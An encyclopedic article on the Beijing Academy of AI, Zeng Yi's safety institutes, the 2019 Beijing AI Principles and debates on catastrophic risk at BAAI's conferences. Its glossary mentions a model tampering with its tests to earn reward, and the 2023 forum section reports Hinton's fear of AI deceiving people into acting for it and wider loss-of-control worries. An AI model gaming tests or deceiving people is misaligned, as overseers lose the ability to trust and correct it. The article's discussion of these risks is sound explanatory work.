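# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing's AI safety and ethics institutes

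## The Beijing institutions and the people who lead them

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research laboratory that opened in Beijing in November 2018 with money from the city government. Chinese sources usually shorten its name to Zhiyuan, and some English ones call it the Zhiyuan Institute. It mainly builds large AI models and publishes them for others to use. In 2019, BAAI led the release of the Beijing AI Principles, an ethics statement. Some of its leaders have publicly warned, over several years, that advanced AI could do enormous harm.

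A second group of researchers in Beijing works more directly on the ethics, safety and long-term risks of AI. It is centred on the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute where Professor Zeng Yi has brought together several smaller organisations.

### A laboratory with a city behind it

Beijing issued an action plan for AI on 14 November 2018 and opened BAAI the same day. According to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city government guided the plan, and the institute was to build an open AI service platform with leading companies and universities in the capital. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018) lists the science minister and the mayor among those who attended. Beijing already had two laboratories organised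 in the same way, one for brain research and one for quantum information. All three worked under the direction of the city and of Haidian, the north-western district that includes Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Zhongguancun technology zone.

Both universities joined BAAI, and so did five companies that Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, named in spring 2019: Baidu (search), Xiaomi (phones), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Megvii (facial recognition) and Meituan (food delivery). In the same report, Zhang Guanglian, deputy head of the city's science and technology commission, said the commission had given BAAI 340 million yuan (about 50 million US dollars at the time) for 2018 and 2019 together. This is the only budget figure attributed to an official, and figures for later years circulate online without a source. Haidian added office space and help under its policies for attracting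 talent. Zhang also said the city would seek the science ministry's support so that BAAI could take on national AI projects.

BAAI spent its early money unusually for a public laboratory. Under its "BAAI Scholars" programme, for which it planned to pick 100 people in 2019, each scientist received a lump sum and decided alone on the technical approach and how to spend the funds. BAAI also set up joint laboratories with companies and universities, and let the partner that did the work keep the rights to the results. The joint laboratory with Megvii, the first partner, released Objects365, a collection of more than 600,000 images for training computers to recognise objects, in which people had marked some ten million everyday items.

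Because of this design, many of BAAI's scientists have their main jobs elsewhere. In November 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government said the research team had more than 260 people, of whom 94 were part-time scholars and over 160 were full-time researchers and engineers. A paper with BAAI's name on it may therefore be largely the work of a professor at Tsinghua or Peking University. The city government also said that BAAI's goal for its first decade was to rank among the world's top three AI research institutions by 2028.

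Sources disagree about what kind of organisation BAAI is. On its page at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, it describes itself as a "private non-profit organization". The Wire China, a news magazine, calls it "state-controlled" in a set of profiles from early 2025. In Chinese administrative language it is a "new-type research and development institution", a category for which the city issued trial rules in 2018. At BAAI's 2019 conference, Huang Tiejun, then its president, cited those rules when he explained how it works, Huanqiu reported. These labels conflict less than they seem to, because BAAI is not a city department and has companies among its members, but the city founded it, paid for much of its start and remains involved. The mayor, Yin Yong, opened BAAI's annual conference in June 2025 and promised stronger and longer-term support for AI, according to the Beijing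 Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). "Private" probably describes how BAAI is registered and is a poor guide to who has a say in it.

### From WuDao to models of the physical world

BAAI became widely known through WuDao, a family of large neural networks that generate text and images. It showed a first version early in 2021. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reports that BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 on 1 June 2021 and that the model had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than the 1.6 trillion of the previous record holder, Google's Switch Transformer. Coco Feng, in the South China Morning Post, dates the announcement a day earlier. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University and BAAI's vice director of academics, led the more than 100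 scientists who worked on the model.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model works, although size made the headlines. BAAI's current president, Wang Zhongyuan, made a similar point in January 2026, when BAAI published its yearly list of technology trends. "The competition is no longer about how large the parameters are," he said, as Zhang (2026) reported for the business site TMTPost. BAAI wants instead to build a world model, a system that represents space, time and cause well enough to predict what will happen next in physical surroundings.

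Several of its recent releases are steps in that direction. Emu3 splits text, images and video into small units called tokens and learns to predict the next token in any of these media. Nature published the work in January 2026. Brainμ 1.0 applies the same method to brain recordings. It converts signals from humans, macaques and mice, which laboratories record with very different instruments, into a common set of tokens, according to Huanqiu's report on the 2026 BAAI conference, *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). Another model, still in development in June 2026, is meant to predict the next state of a physical scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. In June 2025 BAAI launched RoboBrain 2.0, an open model for robots that Wang called the most powerful of its type (The Express Tribune, 2025).

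BAAI also writes software for other laboratories, including FlagOS, which lets large models run on chips from different makers. This matters more in China than elsewhere because US export controls restrict the supply of the best chips, and BAAI itself has been on a US export-control list since March 2025. Version 2.0 of FlagOS came out at a forum in Zhongguancun in March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

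BAAI reported more than 200 open models and over a billion downloads in a press release carried by Barchart (2026). Both figures are self-reported, and downloads measure use only loosely because they include repeated and automated fetches. Still, openness is central to how BAAI works. It also affects safety, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

### Who runs BAAI

English sources variously translate *yuanzhang*, the title of the person who runs BAAI, as dean, president or director. A chairman (*lishizhang*) heads the board that oversees the laboratory.

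Zhang Hongjiang was BAAI's founding chairman. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), a record of a forum on AI governance, names him as its founder. According to The Wire China's profiles, he earned a doctorate in Denmark, helped set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and later ran the software company Kingsoft. By early 2025 he was no longer chairman and was a partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital.

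Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was BAAI's first president and is now its chairman. He works on machine vision and brain-inspired computing, and he has been a member of the Communist Party for almost three decades. In a May 2025 interview that his laboratory at Peking University (2025) summarised, he said BAAI should do what universities cannot do and companies do not want to. He called BAAI the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing and described the companies that come out of it as a by-product.

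Wang Zhongyuan, born in 1985, is the president of BAAI. He did research at Microsoft and Facebook and then worked at Meituan, a BAAI member company.

### The Institute of Automation and Zeng Yi

CASIA is at a different level of the Chinese state because it belongs to a national body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Wire China (2026) describes the academy as central to the Communist Party's ambition to overtake the United States in science. CASIA is an AI and robotics research institute, not an ethics institute, and it has close ties to business. For example, a photo feature from the academy shows the scientist Wang Jinqiao heading back to a company in July 2025 after a meeting at CASIA.

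Zeng Yi, a professor at CASIA, is its most important figure on ethics and safety and the national academy's best-known safety researcher. He builds AI systems that work as much like the human brain as possible. When The Wire China profiled him in early 2025, he was 42 and had already joined a United Nations advisory body on AI and become founding director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal body.

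Officials also move between government and the research institutes. Yin Hejun, the party secretary of the science ministry since autumn 2023, was earlier a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a deputy mayor of Beijing. Wu Zhaohui spoke at the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain as vice-minister of science, and by early 2025 he was a vice-president of the academy. Officials like these know the research institutes from experience, which makes it easier for scientists to get a hearing but doesn't show that the officials take their advice.

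### The companies around them

The researchers have at least as many links to industry. Tang Jie, who led the work on WuDao, also co-founded Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known developers of language models, which grew out of Tsinghua. Zeng Guoyang, the technical chief of the start-up ModelBest, worked at BAAI before co-founding the company in 2022. In June 2026, ModelBest and BAAI launched a joint programme for young firms. Zhang Hongjiang's investment firm has invested in ByteDance and Meituan, both BAAI members. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* records a nickname for BAAI, the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the 1920s military school whose graduates later commanded China's armies.

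BAAI's leaders know the engineering of the AI systems whose dangers they discuss well, because they, their colleagues and their former students build them. These ties also give them professional and sometimes financial reasons to want the industry to grow. The city wants it to grow too. More than 100 Beijing companies, including Baidu and ModelBest, exhibited at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Hardcore Innovation Power Shines on Global AI Stage* (2026).

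The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is easy to mistake for BAAI, but it is a separate organisation with its own city and ministry support. Zhu Songchun of Peking University founded it in 2020. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models and looks for ways to learn from small amounts of data. The Wire China's profiles list Zhu as a director at BAAI, which may be because they confuse the two institutes.

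### Some terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. BAAI's WuDao 2.0 was arguably one in 2021, but no developer would call it one today. China's leading general-purpose models now come mostly from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so any Chinese rule for frontier models would apply mainly to them and much less to BAAI.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever the designers managed to measure. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the reward.

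*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. One route is misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. The other is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Better alignment makes loss of control less likely but does not solve the problem of misuse, because a system that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to kill people.

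An *AI safety institute* (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies or tests the risks of advanced AI. Britain set up the first in 2023. China's counterpart is a network of institutions rather than a single body.

The Chinese word *anquan* causes more misunderstanding than any of these because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually refers to harm from a system that malfunctions or escapes control, and AI security to attackers, leaks and threats to the state. *Anquan* can cover all of these, as well as the control of online content. When Britain changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, a Chinese translator could have kept the same word. Translators into English have to choose between the two, and they do so inconsistently. The English title of a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun and six colleagues refers to the "security risks" of artificial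 general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, but much of the paper concerns models that nobody can interpret or control, which English-speaking researchers would call a safety problem. An official Chinese call for more AI *anquan* might therefore mean protection against hackers, tighter censorship or research on loss of control, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text. The word *shikong*, which means "loss of control", is much clearer.

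## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, six months after it opened. They consist of fifteen short paragraphs, in Chinese and English, on how people should develop, use and govern AI. Zeng Yi led the drafting and BAAI led the release, according to the full text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The previous December, in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) had compared similar statements from research institutes, governments and companies.

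Accounts of the release differ on its date. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, and New America's *Translation* of a later government document both give 28 May. But Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published on 26 May, gives 25 May. Xinhua also calls Zeng the director of BAAI, but Huang Tiejun held that post.

The companies' role is less clear. Tsinghua University, Peking University, CASIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology endorsed the principles on the day. TechNode adds Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to the endorsers, and MIT Technology Review, in an article reposted by Finadium, listed them among the organisations that helped develop the code. The full text names no company but lists an industry alliance, AITISA, which Xinhua described as a league "involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent".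 The three companies therefore probably endorsed the principles only as members of the alliance, and may not have made commitments of their own.

The national government did not issue the document. TechNode thought the science ministry, which backs BAAI, had very likely approved the text. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use* says the ministry and the city commissioned it but gives no evidence. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study from a German think tank on China, attributes the text to discussions BAAI led among universities and companies.

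### What the principles ask, and of whom

Under the seven principles on research and development, developers should work for the good of humanity and nature ("Do Good"), respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights ("For Humanity") and reduce the ethical, legal and social risks of their products ("Be Responsible"). They should keep making their systems more reliable and controllable ("Control Risks"), and fairer, more transparent and easier to audit ("Be Ethical"). They should also make AI benefit people whom its applications easily neglect ("Be Diverse and Inclusive") and support open platforms so that nobody monopolises data ("Open and Share").

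The three principles on use cover users and the people a system affects. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended and to avoid misusing it. Those affected should give informed consent and receive training to help them adapt to AI in "psychological, emotional and technical aspects". The consent principle is the most specific in the document because it calls for a mechanism that lets people withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens.

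The five governance principles recommend being cautious with applications that could have huge effects on employment, and cooperating across fields and borders. They also recommend regularly revising AI rules as the technology changes, writing more detailed guidelines for particular uses, and planning for the long term.

Only two of the fifteen principles name the people who must act. "Be Responsible" addresses researchers and developers, and "Use Wisely and Properly" addresses users. The others use phrases such as "measures should be taken" or research "should be encouraged", without specifying who should act. No principle mentions the state as a user of AI, for instance in policing.

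### Control, racing and superintelligence

Three of the clauses bear on the safety work that BAAI and Zeng's institutes took up later.

"Control Risks" lists four qualities that developers should keep improving to protect the data, the AI system itself and its surroundings: maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability. Controllability is the closest the document comes to addressing the fear that people could lose control of an AI system, but the word was already in official use. The State Council, China's cabinet, had promised "safe, reliable and controllable development of AI" in its 2017 plan, as MERICS notes. Officials could apply the word to a driverless car that brakes on command or to an industry that the government can steer. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), an essay on the website that hosts the principles,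 still describes the goal of AI safety with the same three adjectives.

The clause also calls for improvement without setting a minimum standard or a point at which developers should stop. A developer whose system is slightly more controllable than last year's has complied, even if nobody can reliably shut it down.

"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for a global system of AI governance that would, among other things, "avoid malicious AI race". In a race, a developer who fears losing has a reason to skip safety tests. The drafters do not explain "malicious", and the word leaves room for ordinary competition. China's government wanted that competition because it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

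The same clause contains the document's most original idea, "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal's essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, traces it to the principle of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which forms of life evolve together instead of competing. Zeng took the idea further in an interview quoted at length in Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022). He called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" because they neglect nature and because future AI systems might become conscious or moral agents. He said human beings would then have to change as well. This conflicts with the rest of the document, because if an AI system could be a moral agent, it is no longer obvious that people should make it ever more controllable. The drafters do not discuss the conflict.

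MERICS is more suspicious of this vocabulary, treating harmony and the "community of common destiny" in the document's preamble as part of a political project to keep the regime stable and advance its interests abroad. Zeng may well believe in symbiosis as a philosopher, even if the state finds the word useful. Zhu writes that when Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, some governments' representatives objected to the wording. The final text refers instead to "peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

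"Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the risks of augmented intelligence (roughly, machines that extend human abilities), artificial general intelligence, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It adds that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI always remains beneficial. The wording is mild, with no forecast of when such systems might arrive, no mention of extinction, and no suggestion that anyone should slow down.

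The clause's inclusion is still notable. According to MERICS, when China's leaders discussed the long-term challenges of AI, they meant issues such as unemployment and changes in social ethics. Zeng and BAAI put superintelligence into a document that China's leading universities endorsed, which gave later researchers a respectable source to cite. OpenAI had published a charter about artificial general intelligence a year earlier, in both English and Chinese, so Gal's Nesta essay overstates the case when it calls the long-term outlook unique among global principles.

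### The OECD principles of the same week

On 22 May, three days before BAAI's event, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, released its own five principles on AI, along with five recommendations to governments. TechNode found them bland and thought the Beijing text had more substance, partly because it separates research, use and governance and acknowledges the risks of general AI and superintelligence.

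The two documents also differ in their political values. MERICS links China's absence from the OECD principles to their emphasis on democratic values and human rights. The Beijing text mentions rights, freedom and dignity but not democracy.

The OECD text also has more standing with governments, including China's. BAAI and its partners could speak only for themselves, but the Chinese government, as a G20 member, signed the G20 AI Principles, which the G20 drew from the OECD's. The G20 principles are not binding, but they commit the Chinese government, at least on paper, to more than the Beijing AI Principles do.

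### The reception in 2019

Foreign commentators quickly noticed that the document resembled Western ones. In the article that Finadium reposted, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who co-chaired an AI council at the World Economic Forum, said the similarity "makes us quite optimistic". MIT Technology Review itself wrote that one could easily dismiss the talk of privacy as disingenuous, but that it showed a surprising willingness in Chinese policy circles to discuss such matters. *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a note from the law firm CMS, expressed much the same view.

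Others objected to the lack of detail. TechNode called the document "yet another list of feel-good sentiments" with no concrete steps for carrying them out. The blogger greentfrapp (2019) thought in *Beijing's AI Principles* that the general language might mean little work had gone into the document. The blogger also compared the Chinese and English versions and found no significant difference apart from some mistranslations, so BAAI does not seem to have written a softer text for foreigners.

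Gal disagrees about the detail and describes the document's goals and practices as "detailed and action-oriented". She had a professional connection to Zeng, having spoken at the first workshop of a Chinese-British research centre that he co-led. The text supports the critics, since none of its fifteen paragraphs contains a deadline, a test, a penalty or a body responsible for checking. Gal points out that an industry pledge drafted the same month under another ministry did call for ethical reviews and supervision.

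The most serious objection concerned surveillance. TechNode thought the drafters had probably written in good faith but found their principles hard to take seriously given what the Chinese state was doing with AI. It cited mass surveillance of ethnic minorities and the police camera programmes Skynet and Sharp Eyes. It also noted that Alibaba had brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai in May 2019, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. Alibaba's industry alliance endorsed the principles that same month.

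Vague wording makes this problem worse. Hannover Messe observed that people could interpret such general rules quite differently, and the police could describe a camera network as promoting "the progress of society". According to MERICS, China's leaders see no contradiction because they rank national security and stability above individual rights. The contrast remains, and *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Australian think tank, covers censorship by Chinese language models and the use of AI in policing and the courts.

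Zeng gave his fullest answer on enforcement in October 2020, when Jia asked him whether AI projects should have to pass an ethics board, as medical research does (Jia 2020, *Yi Zeng*). Zeng supported ethics committees "in theory", presenting them as a service to universities and companies. He also wanted public online platforms where anyone could evaluate a project or get training. He said scientists should regulate themselves more, but the government's "top-down design and execution are essential". AI engineers, he said, have almost no training in ethics, unlike doctors. He had started an ethics course at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2018, and more than 80 per cent of its students came from engineering.

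This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about enforcement, although it left most of the work for later. It does not address state surveillance. Zeng came closest in a reply about the pandemic, when he said that people would accept data collection if companies and officials kept the data safe. Neither he nor the interviewer brought up policing or minorities.

### Principles for children

The drafters expected to write more specific rules, and the principle "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for them. The clearest result is *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, which BAAI issued in September 2020. Zeng, Kang Sun and Enmeng Lu wrote it, according to *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list of publications by Zeng's group.

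The children's principles have four parts, on values, children's rights, the responsibilities of those who make AI, and governance. They draw partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and are more concrete than the 2019 text. Developers should collect only necessary data, with a guardian's informed consent, and let families refuse, erase data or revoke permission later. They should tell children clearly when they are dealing with a machine or with content that is not real, and listen to children's opinions. The children's principles make the 2019 principle "Control risks" stricter by asking that products for children meet higher standards of reliability and controllability than other products, because nobody yet knows how AI affects a child's mind. They also call for "strict review and accountability mechanisms" and severe punishment for those who use AI to violate children's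 rights, but leave lawmakers to establish these.

Fifteen organisations endorsed this document, and this time several companies did so under their own names, including Xiaomi, Megvii and the tutoring company TAL. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent are not on the list, but the industry alliance is.

UNICEF was drafting guidance on the same subject that year, with very similar headings on fairness, privacy, safety and explanation (UNICEF, 2020). Its *AI for children* lists Zeng among the project's experts.

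### Did anyone change what they did?

BAAI set up an ethics centre under Zeng. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the Cambridge research centre LCFI, calls it the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. GESDA, a Swiss science foundation, uses "Ethics and Safety" in the centre's name, and Tsinghua University uses "Ethics and Governance". These are probably three names for one centre. MERICS describes the centre's work as research on ethics, governance and sustainable development. None of these sources mentions a procedure for reviewing BAAI's own models, so it is unclear whether anyone checked WuDao against the principles before its release in 2021.

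Zeng told Jia that BAAI was also working with Megvii, universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on a platform for data privacy and safe machine learning. Megvii was an awkward partner because MERICS names it among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. MERICS also reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could identify Uighurs.

There is little evidence that the companies endorsing the principles changed their practices. MERICS found in 2021 that few Chinese companies had turned their ethical commitments into procedures. Megvii was an exception, with an ethics committee that could conduct investigations and advise the board. However, one of the foreign experts listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

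Xue Lan, who headed the national committee on AI governance, was more positive in Yicai Global's *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*. He said more companies had adopted internal policies, but urged them to do more on privacy. But he was crediting the national principles of June 2019, which his own committee had written, rather than BAAI's.

China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026) reports that China has launched a pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI, starting in selected provincial-level regions. The launch came seven years after BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, and the report does not connect the two.

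## The annual BAAI Conference as a place to debate catastrophic risk

The Beijing AI Principles encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence but provided no forum for debating them. BAAI's annual conference has at times been that forum. BAAI has held it every year since 2019, in recent years in June, in the Zhongguancun technology zone. It is mainly a technical meeting, where researchers present new work and BAAI launches its latest models. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023), it is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that families across China watch at the lunar new year.

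Liu Sitong (2026) reported in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* that more than 600,000 people registered for the conference's first eight editions. In its press release on Barchart, BAAI claimed more than 10,000 visitors and over 5 million online viewers for 2026 alone. These figures are hard to check, and an online viewer may have watched for only a few seconds. The number of experts has changed much less. China Policy counted more than 200 scholars and practitioners in 2023, and Liu Sitong also reported more than 200 for 2026.

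Each conference opens with a plenary session where officials and famous scientists speak, followed by forums on single topics. Outside organisations help run some of the forums. In 2024, for example, BAAI gave one to the Chinese community of LF AI & Data, an open-source software foundation to which BAAI belongs (LF AI & Data, 2024). A safety forum may therefore reflect a partner's interest as much as BAAI's own.

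The officials who attend are senior, though not from the very top of government. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science, and Yu Yingjie, a deputy mayor of Beijing, spoke at the opening in June 2023. Wu went to the Bletchley summit five months later. The mayor of Beijing attended the conference in 2025.

### The safety forum of June 2023

Debate about catastrophic risk at the conference probably peaked in 2023. ChatGPT had been released half a year earlier, and in May hundreds of industry leaders had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 10 June, the conference held a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment.

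Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and takes no government money, co-hosted and moderated the forum. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. Non-specialists could watch too. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) advertised a live stream on Weibo and WeChat, two of China's largest social networks, and promised an "AI brainpower feast".

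Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened the forum by video to a packed hall. He predicted that within ten years AI might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" and produce more than some of the largest companies. He argued that countries would have to manage the danger together before they could share in that wealth. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he proposed that countries agree on international norms through a process open to all, and that they find ways to verify that others are developing powerful systems safely. He suggested that scientists could start before governments did, by sharing what they learn about safety while keeping their commercial secrets.

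Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. According to Global Times (2023), he admitted that verification would not be easy. It may be harder for AI than for nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy in minutes.

He also described scalable oversight, a technical approach in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. This help is useful because people cannot check every step of work that is too long or difficult for them. Part of the problem remains, though, because somebody then has to trust the supervising system.

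Altman, who had a reason to flatter his hosts, said that alignment needed the best minds from around the world and that China had some of them. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) pointed out that his company did not offer ChatGPT in China. In response to questions, he said OpenAI would try to build GPT-5 at some point, though not soon.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was most worried about the apparently unconstrained competition between technology companies like Altman's. These companies had already said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. Russell said people might lose control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. He wanted governments to regulate AI and companies to rethink their strategies.

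Russell supported this with an argument about engineering, reported in Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Aeroplane designers can explain how the shape of a wing and the power of an engine keep a plane in the air, but builders of language models don't fully know what properties their models have and cannot trace those properties to anything inside them. Russell did not think the models of 2023 were close to human intelligence. In his view, they did not understand the world and were only one piece of a puzzle whose other pieces nobody had yet identified.

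Russell's partner in this conversation was Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, who heads an institute at Tsinghua and trained many of China's best computer scientists. Yao worried more about the owners of AI than about AI itself. He said that machines might try to change how people behave, or more precisely, that their owners might want to and could hide that intention inside complicated programs. He concluded that people would have to solve their own problems before they could work out how to control AI.

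Better alignment would not remove this danger, because it comes from misuse, and Yao proposed a political remedy. He said countries should agree on how to govern artificial general intelligence now, while no one had built it and no arms race had begun. He did not explain how they could reach agreement when each had reasons to build it quickly.

### Whether people could control a more intelligent machine

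Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, closed the forum. He had left Google the month before to speak freely about the risks, and he used part of his lecture to explain what had changed his mind.

Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so engineers can copy what a network has learned onto any number of machines. Hinton had been studying an alternative without that separation, which he called "mortal computation". In this approach, a network learns to exploit the analog quirks of the particular chip it runs on. This could save a great deal of energy, but the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. He had also developed the Forward-Forward algorithm, a training method that might suit such hardware and had done well on small collections of images. His research led him to conclude that artificial networks might soon become more intelligent than biological ones,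 much earlier than he had once thought.

His greatest fear was deception. A system very good at deceiving people would not need a body or weapons, because it could persuade people to act for it. He gave the example of people who invade a building in Washington because someone has convinced them that they are saving democracy. He said he could not see how to prevent this. He saw one small advantage in the fact that AI systems had not evolved, and so might lack the aggressive, competitive goals of apes and humans. But he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent being controlled a much more intelligent one.

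Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with him about timing and control. LeCun told the same conference that AI was "nowhere near reaching human-level intelligence". A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, he said, while no machine could do so without a great deal of engineering, mapping and sensors. Language models learn only from text, so they lack access to most of what people know about the physical world. They also perform a fixed number of computing steps between question and answer, which in his view left them unable to reason or plan as people do.

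LeCun proposed a different kind of system, which would learn how the world works by observing it, predict the results of its actions and choose the actions that scored best on a cost function, a formula that rates how good or bad an outcome is. He thought such systems would have something like emotions, because they would expect outcomes and judge them. He also thought they would be safe, because people would write the cost function and so the systems would have no wish to dominate anyone.

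Russell and LeCun agreed that language models lacked something essential. LeCun found this reassuring, but Russell thought it meant that people were releasing systems they did not understand. Hinton and LeCun both thought that machines might not share the human drive to compete, though Hinton only hoped for this, while LeCun expected designers to ensure it.

LeCun's reassurance depends on whether anyone can write a cost function that captures what people want. He treated this, which is the alignment problem, as engineering that designers would manage. A system that plans well is better at finding outcomes that score well for reasons its designers did not foresee. His argument about timing was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By 2026, the conference was devoting much of its programme to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

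Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, was more hopeful than Hinton or Russell that people could understand AI systems. He recommended mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network produces its results internally. He pointed out that neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons at a time and must respect the ethics of experimenting on living beings, while researchers studying an artificial network can measure every neuron and connection and change any of them. He thought that if enough people joined the field, it might one day produce a system guaranteed to be trustworthy.

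Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner, was less confident. He called a system explainable if a mathematical model, or another model people can understand, describes its behaviour. Many AI systems fail that test, and he asked how anyone could then check their properties or intentions. Tegmark described being able to measure every connection in a network, but his guarantee would also require a model that people can understand, which measurement alone does not provide.

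### How much of a debate it was

Speakers at the 2023 conference disagreed about how soon the danger would come, where it would come from and whether anyone could remove it. Most of them gave separate lectures, several by video, and Russell and Yao, who held a conversation, both wanted stronger governance. Visitors therefore had to compare Hinton's fears with LeCun's confidence largely on their own.

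This is a weakness because Chinese scientists seem to have few other occasions for such arguments. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found the views of several leading Chinese researchers broadly reasonable but "somewhat fuzzy", as if nobody had pressed them hard on the details. Two days of lectures are unlikely to change that. But the essay also points out that speeches at events in China are among the most authoritative opinions on AI risk that ordinary Chinese people hear, so it matters that Hinton's warning was live-streamed.

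Press coverage was more favourable to cooperation than to regulating Chinese developers. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) quoted Tegmark praising "Chinese wisdom and leadership" and welcoming the Global Security Initiative, a Chinese government foreign policy programme. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that large models could be a matter of life and death for human society. He thought limited cooperation was possible but that tension between China and the United States would make international rules hard to achieve.

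BAAI's own launches during the same two days were less consistent with the warnings. It released WuDao 3.0, a series of language, image and video models, and open-sourced all of them. The licence for the language models, called Aquila, allowed commercial use. BAAI said Aquila met China's data requirements, but China Policy doubted this because BAAI had not published the training data or specified which requirements it meant. Huang Tiejun presented the models at the opening and spoke at the safety forum about how hard it would be to control something more intelligent than people. If Russell was right that developers do not understand their models, BAAI may not have understood its own well enough to open-source them. Altman, however, described open-sourcing more of OpenAI's models as a contribution to safety.

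The forum may have influenced BAAI. Zhang Hongjiang, then its chairman, told Knight (2023) that BAAI had long focused on more immediate risks but would "definitely have more efforts working on AI alignment".

### A Chinese safety institute, and a mayor's speech

In June 2024, a panel at the conference discussed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute in reply to Tegmark. The question was practical because the new foreign institutes would need someone in China to talk to. China presented its counterpart, the CnAISDA network, in February 2025, but the timing alone does not show that the panel contributed to its creation.

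At its 2024 conference, BAAI also forecast that large models would move from language to several media at once and then to models of the physical world. Its research since then has followed that path, which is close to what LeCun had recommended at the previous year's conference. It is unclear whether his scepticism about risk also persuaded BAAI.

The next conference opened on 6 June 2025, less than three months after the United States put BAAI on its Entity List. The two keynote speakers named by the Beijing Municipal Government both work in Canada. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal is one of the most prominent scientists to warn that people could lose control of AI. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards.

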